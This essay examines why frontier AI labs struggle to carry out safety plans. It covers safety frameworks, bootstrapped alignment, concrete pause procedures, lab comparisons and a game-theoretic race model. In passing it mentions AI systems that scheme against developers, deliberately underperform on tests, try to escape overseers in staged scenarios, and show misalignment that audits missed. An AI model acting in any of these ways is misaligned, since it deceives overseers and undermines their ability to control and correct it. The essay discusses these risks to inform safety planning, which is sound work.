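# Organizational obstacles to running a safe frontier AI lab: incentives, staffing and the need for a concrete safety plan

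## What a safety plan asks of the organization that carries it out

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the best-known examples, have all published policies for handling models that could cause severe harm. A technically sound policy can still fail because rivals are close behind, investors expect returns, nobody has clear authority to say no, or the staff don't follow the procedures. These are organizational obstacles, as distinct from the technical problem of making a model safe.

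### Training, internal deployment and release

Labs train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so labs guard them against theft. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Finally, the lab releases the model to customers or the public.

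Companies usually use a new model internally between training and release, a stage called internal deployment. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about a model called Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with it as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's jump in ability, dates its release to 7 April. The model was therefore already speeding up AI research before outsiders had it, and a safety plan that starts at release would not have covered those weeks.

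### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The lab sets a capability threshold, or level of dangerous ability, in advance and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must add safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits and tighter protection of the weights.

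Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If tests show that a new model can do this, OpenAI's policy is to withhold it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, for example, a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

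METR counted nine of the twelve frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Implementing and complying are the hard parts, because the organization needs people to run the tests well enough to bring out everything the model can do, read the results, and hold back a product that is otherwise ready.

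Even a lab that does all of this can misjudge a model's safety. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The company has since added tests for those behaviours, but says that catching the most worrying ones before release is still difficult.

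### Bootstrapped alignment

A safety framework determines when a lab must hold back. It doesn't supply a way to make the next model safe. For that, labs lean on what this literature calls bootstrapping: using weaker AI systems, kept in check, to help align stronger ones. (To align a system is to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend.)

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is an early statement of the idea from a lab. OpenAI knew of no solution to alignment that would scale indefinitely, and thought one would be very hard to find. Its more modest goal was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so humans can move from doing the work to reviewing it. The second is that a fairly narrow system, at human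 level in the relevant fields, would be enough, and would be easier to align than one much smarter than its makers.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, gave the general recipe in March 2023. In Arnold (2023), *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, it has four steps:

1. Develop weak AI that helps researchers find techniques for aligning stronger AI.
2. Use those techniques to keep the AI constrained while carefully raising its power, and use the more powerful AI for further alignment work.
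3. Keep up organizational practices which ensure that the lab really does apply its techniques every time. If the next model would be too dangerous, pause until there is a better solution.
4. Arrive at a powerful, aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level ability or better) and do something useful with it.

He also outlined the setup, mostly from memory of a talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Some AIs assist with research. Others try to work out how the assistants function or monitor them for odd behaviour, and these monitors are monitored too. Staff test the systems with staged scenarios in which an AI appears to have a chance to escape its overseers.

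The first step now has some experimental support. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap could be closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

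In a second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods generalized to a benchmark the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 20% for the humans.

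Chen and colleagues regard work on these failures as comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark can measure them. On tasks that are hard to supervise, a flawed human judge may miss the AI's errors. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes current AI as well suited to running experiments, while working out what to aim for and how to measure it is conceptual work with different requirements. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work.

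AI labs are becoming more dependent on AI. By Anthropic's own figure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work over to AI once it can improve itself.

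### The step that usually goes unstated

People debate steps 1 and 2 a lot. Arnold accepts them for the sake of argument and examines step 3, which he calls an implicit assumption that the plan's advocates typically leave out.

Following a safety plan seriously is demanding. Each time the lab makes any of its systems more powerful, decision-makers have to ask concretely whether the next generation is safe to run. They have to consider whether it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources, help many half-autonomous systems collude against people, push the world into slowly optimizing for the wrong measurements, or simulate beings that suffer. Arnold stresses that any one of these dangers is enough to make a system unsafe. Confidence that AI won't improve explosively overnight does not rule out the slower ones.

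Somebody therefore has to treat these questions as their job, and an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility at every iteration. Arnold extends this duty to everyone with power in the lab, including engineers with no management title, since they could take their knowledge to a competitor. If a team isn't ready to stop, he thinks its plan amounts to building AGI and causing a catastrophe. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* also argues that the plan would require significant security and operational competence, and that a lab that intends to rely on such competence should say so. Otherwise, product incentives will probably lead companies to use their research tools to speed up everything, including both alignment and capabilities.

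Arnold found that people at AI labs agreed all this was hard but saw it as less urgent than he did. He thought they placed organizational adequacy somewhere in their top seven priorities, and that unless it was in the top three, the lab wouldn't achieve it and would "inevitably end up causing catastrophic outcomes." He gives three reasons.

- An organization can't have many priorities. If ten things are top priority, several of them will quietly drop out.
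- Steering a culture takes sustained attention, including the attention needed to notice that the culture has gone subtly wrong. Arnold thinks the problem is cultural more than procedural, because people who accept only the letter of a process will cut corners or satisfy its measurements without serving its purpose.
- Projects need owners with the authority to finish them. The chief executive needn't run the effort personally but must clearly back whoever does.

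He doesn't make it the single top priority because a lab also needs excellent researchers and other kinds of operational competence. He adds that halting a project is hard on managers and staff, that small labs should stay small until their culture is sound, and that careful habits form slowly, as hospitals and biology labs show.

Arnold calls this "a pretty strong claim" and isn't sure he can argue persuasively for it. He bases it on a decade of trying to change cultures, and doesn't expect to convince readers whose experience differs. His caution seems right, because his reasons make it plausible that a seventh priority gets neglected, but they don't establish that neglect leads inevitably to catastrophe or that the cutoff is three. One reader, replying to Arnold, also doubted that a company's priorities are the cause at all. The reader argued that most firms with highly developed risk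 management answer to regulators, and that this outside pressure may create their safety culture. If so, a chief executive who moves safety from seventh to third will change less than Arnold hopes.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is an older checklist that covers the same topics from a different starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published it with light edits on 30 May 2022, after years of failing to produce a revision it was happy with. The checklist grades each dimension on a scale that rises from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with higher grades for some dimensions.

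| Dimension | What it means | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Trustworthy people hold legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, including any running AGI | Everyone in command, every board member included, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | The project can keep its findings inside a trusted group, instead of releasing them by default | All staff agree with closure, and information goes only to those who need it |
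| Strong operational security | Outsiders, including intelligence agencies, can't get the code or enough information to recreate it | Major governments can't steal it unnoticed without a nonroutine effort; all staff pass government-style screening |
| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of people now and to a good long-run future | The commitment is explicit, and not destroying humanity comes before anything else that seems like a good idea |
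| Alignment mindset | Somebody can invent deep new safety measures and has the power to impose them; everybody expects alignment to be terribly difficult | That person is technical lead, with effectively unlimited political capital |
| Requisite resources | The project has the computing power, talent and private insights to compete at the frontier | It can get things done two years ahead of anyone else |

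The standards for closure and security depend on a specific scenario. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, the project would unavoidably have an AGI it couldn't yet align well enough to use, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeties and destroy the world. Under that assumption, a single leak is fatal, and guards in the server room seem a modest precaution. A reader who rejects the scenario will want different standards.

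The two lists also differ on delay. Arnold wants a lab that is able to stop. Yudkowsky's six dimensions don't include a capacity to pause, and in his scheme the time for safety work comes from a project's lead over others. In its 2017 strategy summary, quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, MIRI wrote that an adequate project needs a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

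Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest of the six, because he knows of no instructions for acquiring it. He doubts that a brilliant programmer with ordinary caution could succeed by following any written scheme, because some of its ideas will turn out to be wrong and somebody has to notice before they lead to disaster.

### Six steps at nine in ten

Suppose a lab's plan needs six things to go right. The tests run on time, they bring out the model's full ability, the results reach the person who decides, that person has the power to refuse, the company really does stop, and the staff keep the safeguards working. Give each a probability of 0.9. This is a round number for illustration; nobody has measured it. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

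$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

To get the total back up to 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.983. Bootstrapping also repeats these steps with every new model. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all 30 steps over five generations succeed is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. At 0.99 per step, it is about 74%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If six steps each have a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all six succeed can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on how the steps are related. They may share a cause, such as a chief executive who cares about safety, which makes every step more likely to succeed. In the extreme case the steps all succeed or all fail together, and the joint probability is 0.9. The steps may also compete, because the same few people do the testing, monitoring and reporting, and effort spent on one is taken from another. If no two steps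 ever fail together, the probabilities of failure add up to 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance that all six succeed.

A worse problem is that the 0.9 averages over calm and tense periods. A lab needs its plan most when a rival is about to overtake it, which is also when each step is more likely to fail. If each probability falls to 0.6 then, the product is about 0.05. The lab's record in calm years would give little warning of this.

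However, the chance of avoiding disaster is higher than 0.53, which is the chance that everything goes to plan. Monitoring, for example, may catch what a test missed. Arnold writes only that a lab which succeeds at all but one of these things "still can" cause a catastrophe.

### The view that the technical problem dominates

Yudkowsky doesn't think organizations are the main difficulty. When asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether his grim outlook was due to technical or social problems, he answered, "Technical difficulties." In *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that alignment is possible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that the task is too difficult without one.

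Others apply the objection to bootstrapping in particular. *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (Dickens, 2025) argues that the labs propose to use an untried technique on a problem of unknown difficulty that they don't expect to solve themselves. OpenAI had acknowledged a version of this worry in the limitations of its own plan, which said that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it is not properly aligned. Good management can't fix that problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more hopeful about the technical side. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation.

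How much a better-run lab improves the chance of success depends on how likely its safety method is to be sound. Suppose the chance of success is the probability that the method is sound times the probability that the lab carries it out. If the method has a 5% chance of being sound, raising the second probability from 0.53 to 0.9 adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success. If it has an 80% chance, the same improvement adds about thirty. At least on this formula, anyone as pessimistic about the methods as Yudkowsky should expect little from better-run labs.

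But the formula counts every unsound method as a failure and leaves out Arnold's third step. If a lab can notice that its method isn't working and stop, it faces a delay instead of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers that somebody else then builds AGI "3 months or 2 years later", and that no handful of well-coordinated projects can prevent it. At that point the disagreement is about what other labs will do while one waits, and no longer about alignment techniques.

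## What a concrete safety plan contains, and what the published plans leave out

A lab that intends to stop when its safety method isn't working has to know how it will stop. Labs write about this at three levels of detail. A goal is a result they want, such as keeping advanced AI under human control. A policy is a rule for a kind of situation, such as "we will pause if the model crosses the threshold." A plan names the people who will do the work and gives them authority, resources and dates.

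One way to tell a policy from a plan is to give the document to an employee who did not help write it and ask what happens if tonight's test comes back positive. If the document is only a policy, the employee will have to ask someone else.

### From a pledge to instructions

Suppose a lab pledges to pause at a threshold for the automation of AI research, which it defines as a model completing 50 of 100 research tasks without help. (These numbers are invented.) If the lab waits for a score of 50, it will probably stop too late.

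Testers may not bring out everything the model can do. Suppose that in the past, better prompts and tools have added up to 10 points after the testers thought they were finished. Training also continues between tests, which might add another 5. The lab therefore needs to stop while the success rate its testers can measure is still below 50 − 10 − 5 = 35%. There is also luck. If the tasks are independent, the standard error for a model with a true success rate of 35% is

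$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.048.$$

A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or about 8 points, so the lab should pause at a score of 27.

A model whose true rate is 35% has less than a 4% chance of scoring below this trigger. But a model with a true rate of 20%, well below the danger level, will set it off about 6% of the time. Using 400 tasks would halve the margin for luck but wouldn't change the other two. None of these margins covers a model that deliberately does badly on tests, a possibility that Anthropic's researchers take seriously.

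The rest of the pledge needs the same treatment.

| Piece | One executable version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A score of 27 or more on the 100 tasks |
| Test | Testers examine the model each time the training run has used another tenth of its planned computing, and report within three days |
| Decider | The head of safety, by name, with a named deputy; neither reports to the head of product |
| Deadline | The run stops within 24 hours of a positive result. If the test is late or nobody can reach the decider, the run stops anyway |
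| Staff and computing power | Eight testers with no product duties, and 2% of the lab's computing for as long as the run lasts |
| Idle teams | People on the run move to safeguards and older models, on full pay and with their bonuses intact. Nobody starts a similar run under another name |
| Customers | Contracts promise no date for the new model, the old one stays available, and sales staff have a notice ready to send |
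| Resumption | New safeguards pass a test that the lab wrote before the run began, and the decider and an outside reviewer both sign. The pause doesn't lapse with time |

The deadline matters most because it stops the training run if a test is late, an executive is absent or people are still arguing about the results. Under the original pledge, training continues in all three cases. The deadline gives the people who want the run to continue a reason to get the tests done.

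The rows on idle teams and customers belong in a safety document because a few hundred researchers with nothing to do, and a client with a promised delivery date, will press the decider to call the result a false alarm. The lab also has to write the resumption test in advance, because during a pause it will be tempted to choose a test it can already pass.

Labs' recent public statements are much less specific. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these proposals don't define what would trigger or lift a pause, or who would adjudicate.

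### Three attempts at a whole plan

A pause procedure covers only one decision, but three safety researchers have tried to set out everything a lab should do as it works toward AI much more capable than people.

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) lists the goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to meet. Sam Bowman leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, but he gives his own opinion and focuses on technical research. He assumes that AI able to replace people in any remote job is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in a business and political climate not wildly different from today's.

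His list has three chapters. In the first, the lab keeps up with the frontier, largely solves alignment for the earliest such AI, and surrounds it with safeguards that would hold even if it tried to do harm. In the second, AI systems do much of the remaining safety research. By the third, models are broadly superhuman and governments are probably making the biggest decisions, so the lab must have solved alignment "fully, perfectly", or solved a problem nearly as hard, before the second chapter ends.

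In the terms used above, this is closer to an ordered set of goals than to a plan. One reader made a similar complaint in a long reply to *The Checklist*, wanting concrete research bets, an argument that the final state would be acceptable, and plans for the case where the lab finds clear evidence of misalignment or can't reach a reasonable level of safety. In 2025 Bowman conceded part of this on Anthropic's alignment blog, writing that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time, and that "it's even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded."

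In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, considers a lab that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow whatever plan it gets, as long as the delay is no more than three months. He assumes no breakthroughs in alignment, no major changes in governance, no new kind of AI and nobody willing to stop racing. At a minimum, he thinks, the model weights must be secure by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming against its developers.

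Hobbhahn sorts the work into two layers. The first he considers indispensable: model reasoning that people can read, close monitoring, restrictions that would hold against a hostile model, a better understanding of scheming, good tests, and security. The second adds better training methods, longer-term research, openness about the plan, and a safety-first culture.

Some of these recommendations are specific enough to budget for. Every lab should have a full team that only builds and checks monitors. To keep the model's reasoning readable, labs should be willing to pay up to twice as much to run it in normal use, and up to five times as much when the stakes are high. Security staff should get each new model about three months before outside customers do. His top priority for culture is that leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it.

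Hobbhahn calls the post "low-effort" and acknowledges its faults. It doesn't specify how much risk the lab would accept or how much it would spend on safety. It combines safeguards without evidence that they fail independently, and each part could be its own 50-page report. He also notes that the post is inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

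Josh Clymer's plan, also from January 2025, is for an imaginary lab called Magma that is within a few months of the frontier. Magma's sole aim is to prevent extreme outcomes, such as an AI, or a group of people using AI, overpowering democratic governments. Clymer assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that Magma doesn't know how hard safety will be.

His advice changes once AI has made the software side of AI research about three times faster than it was with 2024 systems. Before then, Magma should build more capable models at nearly full speed, giving up less than about 5% of its pace for safety. Most of its safety resources should go into preparation: warning others, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and working on security projects that take years. After that point, Magma should head for one of three outcomes: handing its research over to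 AI systems at least as trustworthy as its own staff, joining a long coordinated pause, or slowing down alone and letting its rivals overtake it.

Clymer says it is hard to give rules for this later period, including when to slow down, so his plan is much more definite about the years when Magma races than about when it might have to stop. The plan also needs a way to test whether the threefold trigger has been met. Magma's managers could argue either way about whether a gain like the roughly fourfold one in output that Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026 would count, because one person's output is not the same as the speed of research.

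Even so, writing a plan in this much detail lets people find out where they disagree, which they couldn't do with a promise to "take security seriously." Hobbhahn wants security at level 4 or above on the research organization RAND's scale once an AI can replace a top researcher. The reader who replied to Bowman thinks level 4 would stop routine attacks by governments but not their highest-priority ones, and wants level 5 once AI makes AI researchers more than five times as productive.

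### The missing government

Hobbhahn expects the US government to help protect the leading project from spies and hackers, but he leaves out the possibility that governments could slow the race, or that labs could ask them to. The first person to reply to him is therefore only partly right to object that he has written a plan for a world where governments don't get involved.

The reader sketches what a government-focused plan would add. Labs would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, and choose and prepare the people who will brief senior policymakers. They would also decide in advance what the trailing companies should do if one lab gets an insurmountable lead, such as merging with it to help or jointly pushing for government action. The reader finds Hobbhahn's assumption plausible, and mainly argues for being much less certain about it.

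The US government has since become heavily involved. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

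Hobbhahn's narrower assumption, that no big new legislation would arrive, has been more accurate at the federal level, where the bills have not become law. The two interventions concerned access to finished models, so they don't show who would stop the training of the next one. But a plan written today needs to cover what happens when an official orders a model offline, including who takes the call and what the lab tells customers.

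### How much of a plan the frameworks contain

The three leading labs' safety frameworks are the closest thing to an official plan that they have published. The Future of Life Institute summarized the frameworks as they stood in June 2026, and the table compares them on some of the elements a commitment needs to be executable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
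| Response to the most serious results | Delay "as needed", but only while the company believes it has a significant lead | Halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical" | No commitment to halt |
| Condition for resuming | A delay can end because the lead has gone | The company has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard | None, as there is no promised halt |
| Responsibility | A Responsible Scaling Officer | A Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can override | Unclear which body could halt deployment independently of executives |
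| Reporting | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Public summaries of test results and of the reasons for deployment decisions | Possible disclosure to governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

No single plan is the easiest to carry out in every part. OpenAI's has the clearest instruction to stop work and the clearest condition for resuming it, although the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has the most already in place, with an officer, a reporting schedule and a published roadmap of safety goals. Google DeepMind's framework would be the hardest to act on, because an employee with an alarming result couldn't learn from it who can stop the work.

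OpenAI's staff compiled a report on the capabilities of GPT-5, and the advisory group concluded that one version had reached the High threshold. Staff then documented the safeguards, and outside testers attacked them. This is good evidence that OpenAI can carry out its procedure for the High level, but it doesn't test the instruction to halt, which applies at the next level up.

All three labs define the trigger poorly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely express thresholds as quantities, so outsiders can't tell what result would require stronger safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adds that frameworks often leave implicit how labs define risk, why they chose their thresholds, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without an explicit link between test results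 and harm, a lab has no principled way to calculate a safety margin like the one in the example.

### What the gradings measure

Several groups have systematically assessed the frameworks, using different methods. METR checks which elements each policy contains. One edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and protection of model weights in eleven. It also noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. This kind of count helps identify missing elements, but it doesn't distinguish vague thresholds from precise ones.

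SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates how well each company's framework covers identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Its detailed assessment gives reasons for 780 ratings, each of one company on one criterion. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak." Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did poorly despite some good safety research because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the exact percentages are out of date.

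The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, with a cutoff of 3 June. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

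The institute gave the three B-, C+ and C for their safety frameworks. SaferAI ranked them in the same order, but the two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

The grade most relevant to planning is for "existential safety," which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table includes both 2025 editions, the Future of Life Institute's summer *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its winter update.

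| Existential safety grade | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | D | F | D- |
| Winter 2025 | D | D | D |
| Summer 2026 | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies in the 2026 edition all got an F. The three leaders' grades, though low, probably still overstate the quality of their planning, because strategy is only one of four indicators in the category. The other three cover internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy at any of the leaders for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and no public plan that quantifies the risk of failure. It says they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

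The slight upward trend means little. The panel is so small that one expert changing their mind could move a grade from D to D+, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also has its own policy position. One of its indicators, in a different category, is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

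A bigger limitation is that the experts mostly graded what companies publish, and the labs may have better plans that they keep private. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with a poor strategy from one that is merely secretive.

### "We do not yet have a plan"

Anthropic apparently has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He thinks the company is making an honest effort but isn't clearly on course to succeed.

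Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, said in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

This is strong evidence, because Hubinger would be among the first to know of a secret plan, and he said there wasn't one while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he was talking about a technical solution. A lab with no method for aligning superintelligence can still have a complete, rehearsed plan for not building it yet. Hubinger's statement makes that plan more important, and Anthropic could write it today without any scientific progress.

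Labs have some reason to keep parts of a plan private, since a detailed security plan would help attackers. Hobbhahn suggests that a lab share its plan in stages, first with its own decision-makers, even if the plan is thin, then with outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and finally with the public as fully as it can. He thinks employees should know if their leaders are willing to take much bigger risks than they are. Publication is also useful to people who think a plan is wrong. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, but they strongly supported its decision to publish one and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

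### Whether detailed plans go out of date

Labs can reply that the field moves so fast that a detailed plan would be wrong by the time anyone needed it, and that flexible principles will serve them better. OpenAI's published principles for safety and alignment begin with "embracing uncertainty." Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and isn't trying to foresee every problem that AI development will raise.

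The three plans above partly support this view. Within two years of Hobbhahn's post, the US government was restricting access to individual models. Bowman tied his checklist to safety levels from a policy that Anthropic has since rewritten. Clymer warned from the start that Magma couldn't follow his playbook exactly.

However, the parts of these plans that aged were mostly forecasts about technology and politics. In the worked example, a lab would need to replace the trigger and the test with every generation of models, which it can do on a schedule. It could keep the named decider, the 24-hour deadline, the rule that a run stops when the test is late, and the promise to protect people's bonuses. Shah's time horizon doesn't count against this either, because a procedure for pausing the next model falls well within five years.

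A harder problem, according to Bowman, is that rules that are much too strict can force a lab into a clearly unwarranted pause, which does the lab great harm and damages its credibility for little benefit. The invented trigger of 27 has this flaw, since it would sometimes halt a harmless model. The reader who replied to him doubts that this would matter in practice, because Anthropic can amend its policy with almost no downside. That reader would prefer labs to commit to a procedure instead of particular safeguards. Labs would explain their tests in advance and tell the public about any departure from them.

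That seems like a good compromise, but if a lab can easily amend its rules to cancel an unwarranted pause, it can cancel a warranted one just as easily. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, and the New York and Illinois laws have similar provisions. Outsiders would learn that a rule had changed, but possibly only after the lab had finished the run that the old rule would have stopped. A lab could close this gap by adding a row to the table that forbids loosening a rule for a run that has already begun.

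## How competition changes what a lab is willing to do

A lab that follows a rule against loosening safeguards partway through a training run gives up little when nobody is close behind but much more when a rival is about to overtake it, and some simple game theory shows why.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their model works like this:

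- Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Safety therefore costs speed.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which every team values at 0.
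- A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would then expect a payoff of almost $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, it expects $s(1 - e)$. So it has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

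$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The highest safety level at which the leader stays in first place is therefore $\Delta/e$, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader chooses this level.

If the leader's advantage is 0.2 and $e = 1$, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With $e = 0.5$, it can maintain 0.4, and the chance is 60%. If it chose a safety level of 0.6 in the second case, the trailing team could win with a level of almost 0.4. The trailing team would prefer that to its expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind, so it would reduce its safety level to win. The leader can be completely safe only if its advantage is at least $e$.

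The $e$ in this formula belongs to the trailing team. However much the leader cares about safety, it can't raise its safety level above $\Delta/e$ and stay first.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for any number of teams and for teams with less information. The table applies their formulas to the case $\mu = 1$, where a team gains as much by giving up all safety as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

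| Chance of disaster | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody knows every team's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every case in the table, but they can reduce it when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

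Risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when a small cut in safety would put it in front. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%, but at $\mu = 4$ and $e = 1$, it raises the risk from about 8% to 23%.

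Nobody knows how to measure $s$ or $e$ for a real lab, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and the runner-up can still make a lot of money. That should make losing a round less frightening. But if AI speeds up AI research, an early lead may grow until nobody can catch up, which would make the race more like the one in the model.

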